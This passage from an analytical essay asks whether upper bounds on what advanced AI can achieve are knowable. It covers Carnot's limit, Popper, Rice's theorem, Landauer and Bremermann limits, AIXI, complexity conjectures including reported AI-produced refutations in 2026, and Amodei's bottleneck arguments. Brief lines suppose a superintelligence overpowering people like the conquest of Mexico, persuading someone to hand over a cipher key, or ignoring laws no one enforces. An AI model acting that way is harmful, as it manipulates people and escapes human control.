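These arguments suggest that strong uncontainability varies by domain, and in some domains we are much better placed than people in the tenth century, who had no tested theory of heat. In 1824, long before air conditioners existed, the French engineer Sadi Carnot derived a limit on engines that turn heat into work. The same reasoning in reverse limits every cooling machine. For example, a machine keeping a house at 20°C when it is 35°C outside can remove at most about 20 joules of heat for each joule of work, whatever its design. An observer can therefore bound the effect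 of an invention without foreseeing how it will work.

A defender of the first position can reply that such a bound limits one quantity but doesn't determine the consequences. No one in 1824 could have predicted from Carnot's limit that cooling machines would help large cities grow in deserts. This is a good reply when the worry is about consequences for society, but anyone who makes it concedes that some upper bounds hold despite what we don't know.

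### Guns and allies in the conquest of Mexico

Yudkowsky and Soares give a historical example of strong uncontainability. They expect a superintelligence to use "weird technology that we didn't even think was possible", and they compare our position to that of the Aztecs facing guns (quoted in Transformer's *Book Review*). They say this is what has usually happened when groups with different levels of technology have met.

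A gun fits the definition. Someone who has never seen gunpowder would learn little about what a gun does by looking at the tube and the powder. But they would learn most of it from the first shot, because people can see what a weapon does without knowing how it works. This kind of surprise therefore matters most when the agent only needs to succeed once.

The Spanish conquest of the Aztec Empire as a whole supports the argument less well than the image of the gun does. Kokotajlo (2020), in an essay for the research project AI Impacts that draws on encyclopaedia articles, recounts how Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons to conquer an empire of several million people. Technology gave the Spaniards an advantage in fights, but Cortés also gained local allies who resented Aztec rule. An Aztec commander who knew nothing about gunpowder could have understood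 the danger of those alliances.

Such a commander could also have set a rough upper bound by predicting that 500 foreigners could not take the capital, Tenochtitlan, alone. As far as we can tell, this would have been correct. The Spaniards fled the city in 1520 with heavy losses. They captured it the next year, with tens of thousands of allies and after a smallpox epidemic had killed many of its defenders.

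A large material handicap can limit an agent even when nobody can predict its plans. If Deep Blue started a game without its queen and rooks, a good club player should beat it, despite being no better at predicting its moves. But Deep Blue has to play with the pieces it is given, whereas Cortés started with 500 men and could recruit more, so a bound based on 500 men stopped being useful once he did. An AI that can invent, buy or recruit might make up for a shortage in the same way, so a handicap bounds it only if something also prevents it from acquiring more resources.

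### Popper on predicting future knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper made a more general argument in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), where his target was the belief that history follows laws from which we can predict its course. We can reconstruct it as follows:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. To predict the content of a future discovery, someone has to state what the discovery is.
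3. If they can state it and have good scientific grounds for it, they have already made the discovery.
4. So nobody can scientifically predict today what they will first discover tomorrow.
5. So nobody can scientifically predict the parts of history that depend on such discoveries.

Popper argued that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre illustrates the point in *After Virtue* (1981) with a story about someone in the Stone Age who predicts that people will invent the wheel. A listener asks what a wheel is, and the speaker invents it by explaining.

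Step 3 works well for the wheel, because describing a wheel is most of the work of inventing it, but it works less well for other discoveries. In 1871 Dmitri Mendeleev used gaps in his periodic table to predict an unknown metal with an atomic weight of about 68 and a density of about 5.9 grams per cubic centimetre. Four years later a French chemist found gallium, which closely matches this description. Mendeleev therefore knew a good deal about the discovery before anyone had made it. Popper could answer that Mendeleev had already made part of the discovery, but then his argument shows only that we can't know the parts of a discovery we don't yet know.

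Even if we accept step 3, it applies only to the content of a discovery. Someone can predict that researchers will develop a vaccine against a certain virus within ten years without knowing its formula, or that a manufacturer's costs will fall by 10% a year without knowing which improvements will reduce them. Carnot stated a limit that applies even to machines he could not have described. Predictions about the rate, field or limits of discovery, including upper bounds, can be wrong, but Popper's argument doesn't show that they are impossible.

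Popper's argument also concerns predictors who try to foresee their own discoveries. A chemistry teacher can often predict exactly what a student will find in next week's experiment. But people who try to predict a superintelligence are more like the student than the teacher. A more capable AI might still foresee what a less capable one will discover.

Defenders of the first position can fairly object that predictions of rates and fields are often too coarse to be useful. A government that knows the number of biological discoveries will double still doesn't know whether one of them will be a pathogen it has no defence against. When a single invention could decide the outcome, we need to know what it will be or have a limit that covers it, and Popper gives a good reason to doubt that we can know what it will be.

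### Rice's theorem and proofs about particular programs

Some researchers go further and argue that advanced AI is provably unpredictable. Yampolskiy offers a short proof by contradiction. Suppose a person could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence. That person could then make the same decisions and would be just as smart, but by definition a superintelligence is smarter than any person.

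This argument extends the Deep Blue argument beyond chess, and its conclusion is just as narrow. Yampolskiy claims only that nobody can precisely and consistently predict a smarter agent's specific actions. He allows that statistical predictions can do better than chance and that we can typically predict a system's overall behaviour. In a later survey, *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), Brcic and Yampolskiy mark the result as proven but not rigorous, and question the definition of "superhuman". A system could be smarter than us in general, yet a specialist could still predict its decisions in some field.

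Yampolskiy describes Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953, as showing that no effective method can decide whether a program will exhibit a particular non-trivial behaviour. More precisely, let φ_M be the function from inputs to outputs that a program *M* computes, undefined for inputs on which *M* never stops. Let *P* be a property that some computable functions have and others lack. Rice proved that no algorithm can take any program *M* and always answer correctly whether φ_M has property *P*.

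For example, let *P* be the property of outputting the word "checkmate" for at least one input, and suppose that an algorithm *D* can detect *P* in any program. To find out whether a program *M* ever stops when it runs on an input *x*, someone could write a program *N* that ignores its own input, runs *M* on *x*, and outputs "checkmate" if *M* stops. *N* has property *P* exactly when *M* stops on *x*, so running *D* on *N* would show whether *M* stops, for every *M* and *x*. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this, so *D* cannot exist. A similar construction works for any other property of this kind.

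Rice's theorem therefore rules out any single method that works for all programs. Fox (2024) emphasises in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that it does not rule out deciding the question for a particular program. For example, it takes one line to prove that a program that outputs "hello" and stops will never output "checkmate". In 2009 a team proved that seL4, an operating-system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C, does what its specification requires. The team designed the kernel so that it could be verified, whereas a method of the kind Rice considered would have to work for any program.

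It is hard to prove what some particular programs will do. For example, a program could test the odd numbers in turn and stop if it finds one that equals the sum of its smaller divisors. Nobody knows whether it would ever stop, but Rice's theorem does not imply that we will never find out.

Fox also criticises an argument by Alfonseca and colleagues (2021), who used Rice's theorem to conclude that nobody can decide in general whether a machine is intelligent. The theorem covers only what a program computes, not how it does so. For instance, a checker can decide whether a program has 50 internal states by counting them. Fox thinks that intelligence depends partly on speed, since we would be less impressed by ChatGPT if it took a year to answer each question. If so, the theorem does not apply to intelligence. Fox's view of intelligence is a conjecture, and he claims only that a general test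 for intelligence has not been proven impossible.

Real AI systems also have limited time and memory, which the theorem doesn't account for. Suppose a model accepts prompts of 100 words from a vocabulary of 50,000 and has to reply within a fixed time. A checker could in principle try every prompt and record the reply, but there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible prompts. As with chess, that is far too many, so researchers would have to find some structure in the model that lets them draw conclusions about many prompts at once.

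This suggests a better argument for pessimism than Rice's theorem. Developers train large models rather than writing them line by line, so the models lack the kind of structure that made proofs about seL4 possible. Even a complete proof about a model's outputs would not establish what people might do with them. These are good reasons to expect proofs about large models to be hard to find and limited in scope, but they don't show that such proofs are logically impossible.

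Yampolskiy also cites the physicist Stephen Wolfram's idea that some complex programs are computationally irreducible, meaning that nobody can predict their behaviour without running them. But he reports Israeli and Goldenfeld's finding that some irreducible processes become predictable when observers ignore the small-scale details, much as we can predict that ice will melt without tracking its molecules.

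### Whether the argument excludes anything

Popper also held that a scientific theory has to rule something out. The claim that an AI might invent something we cannot imagine seems to fail this test. It is compatible with AI curing ageing, and if AI hasn't done so after fifty years, a defender can say that it was not yet smart enough. Because the claim is compatible with every result, it gives regulators little guidance.

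The best reply is that the argument is a criticism of other people's upper bounds rather than a prediction. Someone can point out a gap in a proof without having a counterexample. The argument also doesn't apply to every domain, and Arbital gives tic-tac-toe as an exception. If the argument is right, experts who list the possible ways to solve a hard problem in a rich domain will often miss the one that a more capable agent uses. Researchers could test this by collecting such lists before AI systems attempt the problems. If the lists usually included the successful methods, the argument would be much weaker.

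But a criticism of upper bounds does not establish how likely any particular invention is. An invention we cannot rule out could have a one-in-two chance of being made or a one-in-a-billion chance, and inventions we cannot foresee might help defenders as well as attackers. The physicist Michael Nielsen, whom Yampolskiy quotes, accepts that our predictions may become much less reliable once AI is dominant. He recommends trying to exclude some possibilities, and suggests the laws of physics as one way to do so.

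## The limits that physics, computation and logic set on any AI

Some limits, such as Carnot's limit on the efficiency of cooling machines, hold even for inventions that nobody can foresee. People who think that physics, computation and logic bound every AI rely on such limits, which apply regardless of the AI's design or training.

### Four physical limits on computing

Any AI has to run on a physical machine. Genewein and colleagues list limits that would bind a superintelligence, and four of them are limits on such machines. In the formulas, *c* is the speed of light, *k* is Boltzmann's constant, *T* is the temperature in kelvins, *h* is Planck's constant and *ħ* is *h*/2π.

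| Limit | Formula | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of light | A signal takes at least *d*/*c* to cover a distance *d* | 1 nanosecond for 30 centimetres |
| Landauer's principle | Erasing one bit releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 K |
| Bremermann's limit | A mass *m* processes at most *mc*²/*h* bits a second | 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits a second for one kilogram |
| Bekenstein bound | A sphere of radius *R* containing energy *E* holds at most 2π*RE*/(*ħc* ln 2) bits | 2.6 × 10⁴² bits for one kilogram within a radius of 10 centimetres |

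The speed of light limits how quickly an AI can respond to distant events, and this delay matters most to AIs that think fast. Mars is about three light-minutes away at its closest, so a signal from Mars and a reply from Earth take at least about six minutes in total, however intelligent the AI is. An AI that thinks a million times faster than a person could do about eleven years of human thinking in that time.

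In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, published the principle that erasing a bit releases heat. A bit that could be 0 or 1 is always 0 after erasure, so two possible states of the computer become one. Under the second law of thermodynamics, the number of possible states of the computer and its surroundings together cannot shrink. The number of possible states of the surroundings must therefore grow, and it does so because the computer releases heat into them.

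Hans Bremermann derived his limit in the 1960s by combining Einstein's *E* = *mc*² with the quantum rule that a system of energy *E* changes at a rate of about *E*/*h*. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin later proved a related theorem that gives a limit four times as high. Jacob Bekenstein found his bound in 1981 by considering what happens when an object falls into a black hole. If the object held more information than the bound allows, total entropy would fall, which would violate the second law of thermodynamics.

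An AI that erases bits as it works would run short of energy long before it reached Bremermann's limit. The Sun's entire output, about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, could power roughly 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ erasures a second at 300 K, which is a thousandth of the rate Bremermann's limit allows for a single kilogram of matter.

### A gigawatt at Landauer's limit

Landauer's principle is therefore the most useful of the four for judging how much better computers could get. At 300 K, about room temperature, *kT* ln 2 is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, is 10⁹ joules a second, so it allows at most about 3.5 × 10²⁹ bit erasures a second.

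To compare this with an AI chip, we need to know how many bits the chip must erase for each floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, assume 8-bit numbers. An operation takes in two such numbers and returns one, so it loses 8 bits, which they round up to 10 to cover intermediate steps. A gigawatt at Landauer's limit would then support about 3.5 × 10²⁸ operations a second. They put the chips of early 2025 at about 10¹³ operations per joule, or 10²² a second for a gigawatt. Those chips were about 3.5 million times less efficient than the limit, or 6.5 orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

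The comparison assumes that all the power goes into arithmetic, but real data centres also use power for memory, networks and cooling. A newer chip five times as efficient would narrow the gap of 6.5 orders of magnitude by less than one order.

Refrigerating the chip does not lower the total minimum energy. The minimum heat, *Q* = *kT* ln 2, falls with the chip's temperature *T*, but a refrigerator must do work to pump that heat out. By Carnot's limit, moving *Q* to surroundings at 300 K takes work of at least *Q*(300 − *T*)/*T*. Adding this to *Q* gives 300*k* ln 2, the same minimum as for a chip at room temperature. Only colder surroundings, such as deep space, would reduce it.

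The weakest assumption is that computers must erase bits. A reversible computer keeps enough information at each step to reconstruct the previous one, so Landauer's principle sets no minimum energy use for it. The limit of 3.5 × 10²⁹ is therefore firm for erasures but not for computation in general. Davidson and colleagues accept that reversible computing could raise the ceiling further.

### How much room Forethought thinks is left

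In a note for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, Davidson and colleagues estimate how far AI could progress before it meets physical limits. They measure this progress in effective compute, which counts better software as if it were more hardware. For example, an algorithm that needs a tenth of the computation counts as one order of magnitude of progress.

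| Source of growth | Room left, in orders of magnitude | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Software | About 13, with a range of 9 to 17 | Compare the training of an AI model with human learning, then add room for improving on the brain |
| Chip technology | About 2 with present kinds of chip, about 6 in all | Take an estimate of a 200-fold gain from the research group Epoch, then go on to Landauer's limit |
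| Chip production | About 5 on Earth, and 9 more in space | Raise AI's share of electricity 100-fold and solar energy capture 3,000-fold, then capture all the Sun's output |

The total is about 24 orders of magnitude with energy captured on Earth and 33 with all the Sun's energy. If software were the only thing that could improve, the total would be 13.

Of the figures for Earth, the one for software is the largest and the least certain. Davidson and colleagues estimate that a person uses 10²⁴ operations to learn over a lifetime. They expected GPT-6, which was then a future model, to need 10²⁹, assuming that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-6 would match the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If each of its operations is as useful as one in a brain, people learn with 10⁵ times less computation, so software could improve by at least 5 orders of magnitude. They add another 4 to 12 orders of magnitude because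 people spend little of their lives studying, often learn from poor material, and have brains that evolution found by blind search.

The top of this range is 100 million times the bottom. No theorem implies that software must stop improving at 17 orders of magnitude or anywhere else on this scale. Landauer's principle supports the chip estimate, but the software estimate describes how much progress seems plausible, not an upper bound. Davidson and colleagues call the work a rough research note and say the software and chip limits may be higher. They also set aside regulation and diminishing returns, either of which could slow progress much earlier.

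How much these distant limits matter depends on how fast AI approaches them. The computer scientist Toby Walsh cited fundamental limits as a reason to doubt runaway progress. In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Yampolskiy (2017) replies that such limits exist but may lie far beyond anything we could reach in practice. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, it would use up 24 orders of magnitude of headroom in 24 years. Growth may well slow down first, but even a very distant limit can matter if growth stays exponential.

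Even if we knew exactly how much effective compute was available, we would not know what an AI could do with it. Genewein and colleagues point out that adding computing power to a brute-force search fails in nearly every realistic domain, and that most breakthroughs have come from searching more efficiently.

### AIXI and the highest possible intelligence

A bound on intelligence itself would avoid this problem. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure that makes one possible. Their score for an agent *π* is

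Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) · *V*(*π*, *μ*),

where the sum runs over every environment *μ* that a computer program could generate. *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. *K*(*μ*) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment, also called its Kolmogorov complexity. Simple environments count for more. One that needs a 10-bit program, for example, has about a thousand times the weight of one that needs 20 bits.

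Hutter also defined an agent, AIXI, that gets the highest possible score, so Υ(*π*) ≤ Υ(AIXI) for every agent *π*, including agents that nobody has built or imagined. AIXI starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis and gives the simpler ones more weight. After each observation, it updates the weights by Bayes' rule and chooses the action with the highest expected long-run reward, averaged over the remaining hypotheses.

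No computer can run AIXI. To weigh its hypotheses exactly, a computer would have to determine what every possible program eventually outputs. Some programs run forever without producing any more output, and Turing's 1936 proof implies that no algorithm can identify all of them. For the same reason, no algorithm can calculate *K* or the score that depends on it. Some algorithms approach AIXI from below and improve with more computing time, but the brute-force versions need resources that grow very rapidly with each equal step in intelligence.

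The bound therefore has limited meaning for real systems. No real system scores higher than AIXI, but nobody can calculate how much lower a given system scores. The score is also an average, and Genewein and colleagues note that a specialised program can beat AIXI on a particular set of tasks. AIXI's score therefore does not limit how well another system might design proteins, for example. Because AIXI is a method of learning, the fair comparison is with the procedure that trains a model rather than with the trained model.

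The theory is more informative about the limits of learning from evidence. AIXI's prediction method makes the fewest errors on average over all computable environments, which limits how much any agent can learn from a given amount of data. If two explanations of a disease fit all existing observations equally well, an AI can prefer the simpler one, but it can't discover that the other is true without more data.

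Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, argues that AIXI is not an objective upper bound. The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, or more exactly on the universal machine that interprets it. For an agent that only predicts, a different machine changes the number of errors by no more than a constant, but an agent that acts can permanently harm its own prospects. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter constructed a machine on which AIXI expects disaster if it ever departs from one useless routine. It therefore never departs, and never learns that the disaster would not have happened. AIXI gets the highest score only if the scorer uses the same machine as AIXI.

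Bennett's alternative starts with a finite system that he calls an abstraction layer, such as one specific computer and all its possible states. A task consists of inputs and the outputs that count as correct. Many policies may fit the examples seen so far. Bennett proves that, if all tasks are equally likely, the one with the best chance of also working on new cases is the weakest, meaning the policy that fits the examples and rules out as little else as possible. Choosing this policy is therefore the upper bound on intelligent behaviour within that layer, and the layer itself can be the limiting factor. Bennett concludes that general AI will be safer but more limited than others have theorised.

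His bound avoids the dependence on a programming language only by assuming that every task is equally likely, which people who find simple explanations more successful will dispute. It also assumes that the layer stays fixed, so it no longer covers an AI that changes its layer by building a new sensor or a larger computer.

### Problems that no computer can solve, or not in time

The limits set by logic, including those proved by Turing and Rice, do not depend on any such choice. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that if an algorithm can list a consistent set of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, some true statements about numbers cannot be proved from those axioms. Walsh also pointed out that greater intelligence does not change these results. Yampolskiy replies that a system can be superintelligent without solving unsolvable problems, since there are plenty of solvable ones at every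 level of difficulty.

In *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, Yampolskiy argues for a logical limit on self-improvement with a proof by contradiction. Suppose a program can't solve a problem, so it rewrites its own code and then solves it. The rewriting was part of the program's work, so the program could solve the problem from the start. This reasoning is fair if the program has unlimited time. But capability depends on the time allowed, and a program that spends a year rewriting itself may then solve in an hour what would have taken its first version a year.

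He also reports a result by Matt Mahoney about a program that produces a series of successors without outside help. The Kolmogorov complexity of the *n*th successor can grow only about as fast as log *n*, because the successor can be reconstructed from the first program and the number *n*. This limits how much new information the series contains, but it doesn't limit skill nearly as tightly, since a short program with enough computing time can play superb chess, and a real AI can also take in information from the world.

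Many problems have solutions that would take too long to find. Computer scientists call a method fast if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a fast method can solve. NP is the class of those whose "yes" answers a fast method can check, given suitable evidence. Most researchers believe that P and NP differ, which would mean that some answers are easy to check but hard to find. Nobody has proved this, and Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?*, from December 2026, describes the question as still open.

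If P and NP differ, no AI will have a fast method that finds the shortest round trip through every possible set of cities, which is known as the travelling salesman problem. This would be an upper bound on all AI, but only for exact answers in the worst case. A delivery company needs good routes in ordinary cases, which this bound doesn't rule out.

Eurasia Review gives the example of finding the shortest tour of 24,978 places in Sweden. In March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a tour of 855,597 units. By June researchers had proved that no tour could be shorter than 855,528, so even a superintelligence could have saved at most 69 units, less than 0.01%. The number of possible tours has about 99,000 digits, but the researchers didn't have to list them all to rule out a shorter one. In May 2004, after the equivalent of about 85 years of work by one computer, they proved that Helsgaun's tour was the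 shortest, so no future AI will find a shorter one.

Some problems are harder to approximate. In 3-SAT, the solver is given a logical formula made of clauses such as "x or y or not z" and has to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause holds. If each clause has three different variables, random guessing satisfies seven-eighths of the clauses on average. Johan Håstad proved that if P and NP differ, no fast method can guarantee a noticeably larger share, even for formulas whose clauses can all be satisfied. This result, too, is about the worst case. Programs routinely solve large formulas that come from checking chip designs, because those formulas have structure that the worst ones lack.

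### The Exponential Time Hypothesis and the refutations of 2026

Most claims about how long hard problems must take rest on unproved conjectures. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed a widely used one, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). It holds that there is a constant *c* > 0 such that every method for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(*cn*) steps in the worst case, where *n* is the number of variables. Trying every combination of values takes about 2^*n* steps. According to the hypothesis, a better method can shrink the exponent, but the exponent must still grow in proportion to *n*. Researchers have derived hundreds of results from ETH, and if it is true, each one limits what any solver, human or machine, could finish in a given time.

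On 26 October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof, produced with AI, that the hypothesis is false. The new algorithms run in time 2^(*O*(*n* log log *n*/√log *n*)), where *O* omits a constant factor. As *n* grows, log log *n*/√log *n* shrinks towards zero, so the exponent eventually falls below *cn* for any positive *c*.

There is strong evidence that the proofs are correct, although experts had not finished checking them. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that Lean, a proof assistant that checks each logical step mechanically, verified a slightly weaker running time that still refutes the hypothesis. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Lance Fortnow lists simpler follow-up proofs by Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali. He had not verified the proof himself but thought it safe to treat the hypothesis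 as refuted. Impagliazzo and Paturi are organising an independent review with Ryan Williams of MIT. In The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*, Williams tells AFP that he had long doubted the hypothesis and felt vindicated. The review had not reported by 7 November, according to *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026), and Eurasia Review still described the results as claims in December.

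Researchers soon began to work out which limits would fall. One concerned Cluster Editing, the problem of turning a network into separate, fully connected groups by adding or removing at most *k* links. Earlier work had used ETH to rule out any method whose exponent grows more slowly than *k*. *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) describes such a method, which follows from the faster algorithms for 3-SAT. *Inapproximability of Euclidean Steiner Tree* (2026) still calls the refutations "claimed" and says that many questions about optimal methods would reopen if the refutations are correct.

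Other limits survive with small changes. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, return to a weaker conjecture from 1990, the Satisfiability Hypothesis. It rules out only running times of 2^(*L*^(1−*ε*)), where *L* is the length of the formula and *ε* is any fixed positive number, and the new algorithms are not that fast. They show that many of the old results follow from this conjecture with slightly smaller exponents. Some problems may not benefit from the new algorithms at all. Fortnow says that the best methods for the travelling salesman problem still take about 2^*n* steps, because translating it into 3-SAT adds too many variables. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) finds a similar obstacle for several network problems whose solutions must be connected.

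The new algorithms also have no practical use so far. In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, a preprint written with Anthropic's Claude models, Majdoddin (2026) estimates how large a formula must be before Anthropic's algorithm outperforms the best earlier ones. Even after his improvements, a general formula would need about 2^(8.6 billion) variables. The observable universe contains roughly 2^266 atoms, so nobody could write such a formula down.

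An engineer who relied in October on 3-SAT being slow can therefore still rely on it. But anyone who cited ETH as a limit on every possible AI was probably wrong, and an AI found the mistake. Such bounds are only as reliable as the conjectures behind them, and people's long failure to refute a conjecture is limited evidence that it is true.

AI systems have also produced claims of new limits. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both published proofs that certain easily defined algebraic expressions can't be calculated efficiently. OpenAI also published a method for multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices in about *n*^2.25 steps, with a proof that no method can have a smaller exponent in the standard model of arithmetic. Lean has checked the main claims, but Root.cz found no record of a full human review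 of the algebraic proofs. If these results hold, they are firmer than ETH because they don't depend on a conjecture.

### Deutsch on what the laws of physics permit

The physicist David Deutsch thinks that the laws of nature are the only permanent bounds. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that anything they permit is achievable with the right knowledge. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

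1. Take any physical change, such as making an old body young again.
2. Suppose that nobody could ever bring it about, whatever they knew.
3. Its impossibility would then be a regularity that people could test and explain, which means that it would be, or follow from, a law of nature.
4. So either the laws of nature forbid a change, or someone with the right knowledge could bring it about.

This would make physics the only limit on invention, so someone could eventually find any cure that physics allows. Deutsch holds that people can already understand anything that is understandable, so an AI could exceed them only in speed and memory.

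Genewein and colleagues describe a difficulty they call physical non-universality. Nobody can build every logically possible arrangement of matter within a finite space or with finite energy, and even the arrangements that can be built take time. A one-carat diamond, for example, has about 10²² atoms. If each can be either of carbon's two stable isotopes, carbon-12 or carbon-13, there are 2^(10²²) arrangements, and specifying a typical one takes about 10²² bits of instructions, more than a billion terabytes. Each of these diamonds may be physically possible, but a builder with a smaller memory could never make most of them to order.

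Deutsch could answer that the instructions are part of "the right knowledge", and that a law about finite builders is still a law. Both replies seem fair, but they make the principle less useful for setting bounds. It then implies that a permitted change is achievable given enough knowledge, matter, energy and time, but does not settle whether any actual AI will have enough of them. It also provides no test for whether physics permits a given change.

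### Why the limits leave most concrete feats undecided

A physical limit bounds a particular feat only if we know the minimum resources the feat requires. For breaking a code, we can calculate the minimum energy needed to try every key if each attempt erases one bit. A 256-bit key has 2^256 possible values, so trying them all at room temperature would take about 3 × 10⁵⁶ joules. The Sun will release about 10⁴⁴ joules in its lifetime, so no AI will break the code by this method. However, a quantum computer using an algorithm that Lov Grover found in 1996 would need only about 2^128 steps. Nobody has proved that the usual ciphers have no worse weakness, and an AI might also persuade someone to hand over the key.

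For most of the feats that people hope for or fear from AI, we don't know the minimum resources required. No one can say how many operations, experiments or joules a cure for ageing would need, so no one can compare those minimums with Landauer's limit or the energy of the Sun. We can sometimes learn from nature that a feat is possible. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so physics permits human-level thought at that power, though this doesn't show that anyone can simulate a particular brain in full detail.

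Genewein and colleagues also list imprecise measurement and experiments that have to run in real time as limits, but their list leaves the question about ageing open. They find that it also does not easily settle whether a superintelligence could simulate a full human brain or restore the climate and biodiversity of pre-industrial times.

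## Experiments, time and institutions as the practical limit

Even if physics permits a cure for ageing, someone has to find it, test it and get it to patients, which takes time. People who hold the third position think these steps, more than a lack of intelligence, will limit what AI can do by a given date. They can grant that AI will become far more intelligent than people, because their argument is about what intelligence cannot speed up.

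### Amodei on the marginal returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, examines this argument in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagines an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can direct laboratory equipment through a computer. It runs as millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times faster than a person. Amodei doubts both that such a system would transform the world within days and that it would add very little.

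Amodei borrows an idea from economics to find a position between these extremes. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and once it has run out of planes, hiring more pilots does little good. He suggests treating intelligence like the pilots and looking for what runs short when intelligence is plentiful, and he lists five such factors.

The first practical limit is the speed of the outside world. Cells and animals take time to grow, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. If a project needs *n* experiments in sequence and each takes time *τ*, it cannot finish in less than *nτ*. For example, eight rounds of a six-month animal study take at least four years, however quickly the AI thinks between rounds.

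The second is the need for data. Particle physicists have many theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. Amodei is not sure that superintelligent physicists would do much better, except by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

The third is intrinsic complexity. In a chaotic system, small measurement errors grow exponentially. If the error doubles every day, a measurement a thousand times more precise extends a forecast by only about ten days, since 2¹⁰ is about 1,000.

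The fourth is human constraints, such as legal requirements on clinical trials, people's habits and government behaviour. Amodei thinks regulation or misplaced fear has held back nuclear power and supersonic flight, although both work. The fifth is physical law.

An AI could ignore the human constraints, unlike the others. Amodei says that an AI with good values would not want to break laws or harm people, and he treats an AI with bad values as a separate problem. But a law limits what an AI can do only if someone can enforce it.

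### A century of biology in ten years

Amodei estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of the progress in biology. He thinks more talent could raise this rate at least tenfold. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Some discoveries could also have come sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes.

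He concludes that powerful AI could produce the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He is very sceptical that it could produce 100 years of progress in one year, though he is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10. The last two scenarios have similar average rates, but his views on them are compatible because a single year may be too short for even one long chain of slow experiments, whereas AI could run many such chains in parallel over a decade.

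Clinical trials might also become shorter. Amodei attributes much of their length to drugs that barely work, because testers need many patients to detect a small benefit. The number of patients needed is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so a drug with ten times the effect needs about a hundredth as many. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months, and Amodei thinks two months would arguably have been enough.

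He calls this educated guesswork, and the evidence for the tenfold figure is weak. For instance, the same researchers might make several discoveries because they have better laboratories rather than because they are more talented. Still, one can expect very fast progress, as he does, and also believe that experiments limit it.

### How the slowest step limits a whole project

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl described a limit on how much extra processors can speed up a program. The same formula applies to any project whose steps take place one after another. If a fraction *p* of the original time becomes *s* times faster and the rest is unchanged, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

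1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

Suppose AI makes 90% of a ten-year project instantaneous and leaves the other 10% unchanged. The project then takes one year, so it is 10 times faster, and no further improvement in the AI will help unless it shortens the remaining 10%. If the AI makes the 90% only ten times faster, the project becomes about 5.3 times faster.

Economists have a related idea, the weak link. *The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity* (2025) traces its formal version to Michael Kremer's 1993 "O-ring" model, named after the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. However good the shuttle's other parts were, they could not make up for the seal. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones notes that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. He argues that growth will accelerate only after AI has automated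 the vast majority of such weak links.

Suppose machines make some tasks free and unlimited, and those tasks once accounted for a share *s* of all spending. In a standard model, output then rises by a factor of (1 − *s*)^(1/*ρ*). When tasks are weak links, *ρ* is negative, and the more negative it is, the less an abundance of one task makes up for a shortage of another. At *ρ* = −1, this is Amdahl's formula for the speedup when some steps become instantaneous. Software is about 2% of American GDP, so at that value of *ρ*, unlimited free software would raise output by about 2%.

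The result depends heavily on *ρ*. If AI makes 90% of tasks free, output rises 100-fold at *ρ* = −0.5, 10-fold at *ρ* = −1, and by less than 60% at *ρ* = −5. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) considers values between −0.5 and −5, and finds that more negative values delay growth until late in the process. The gains still arrive if full automation is possible, because automating the final tasks removes the remaining bottlenecks.

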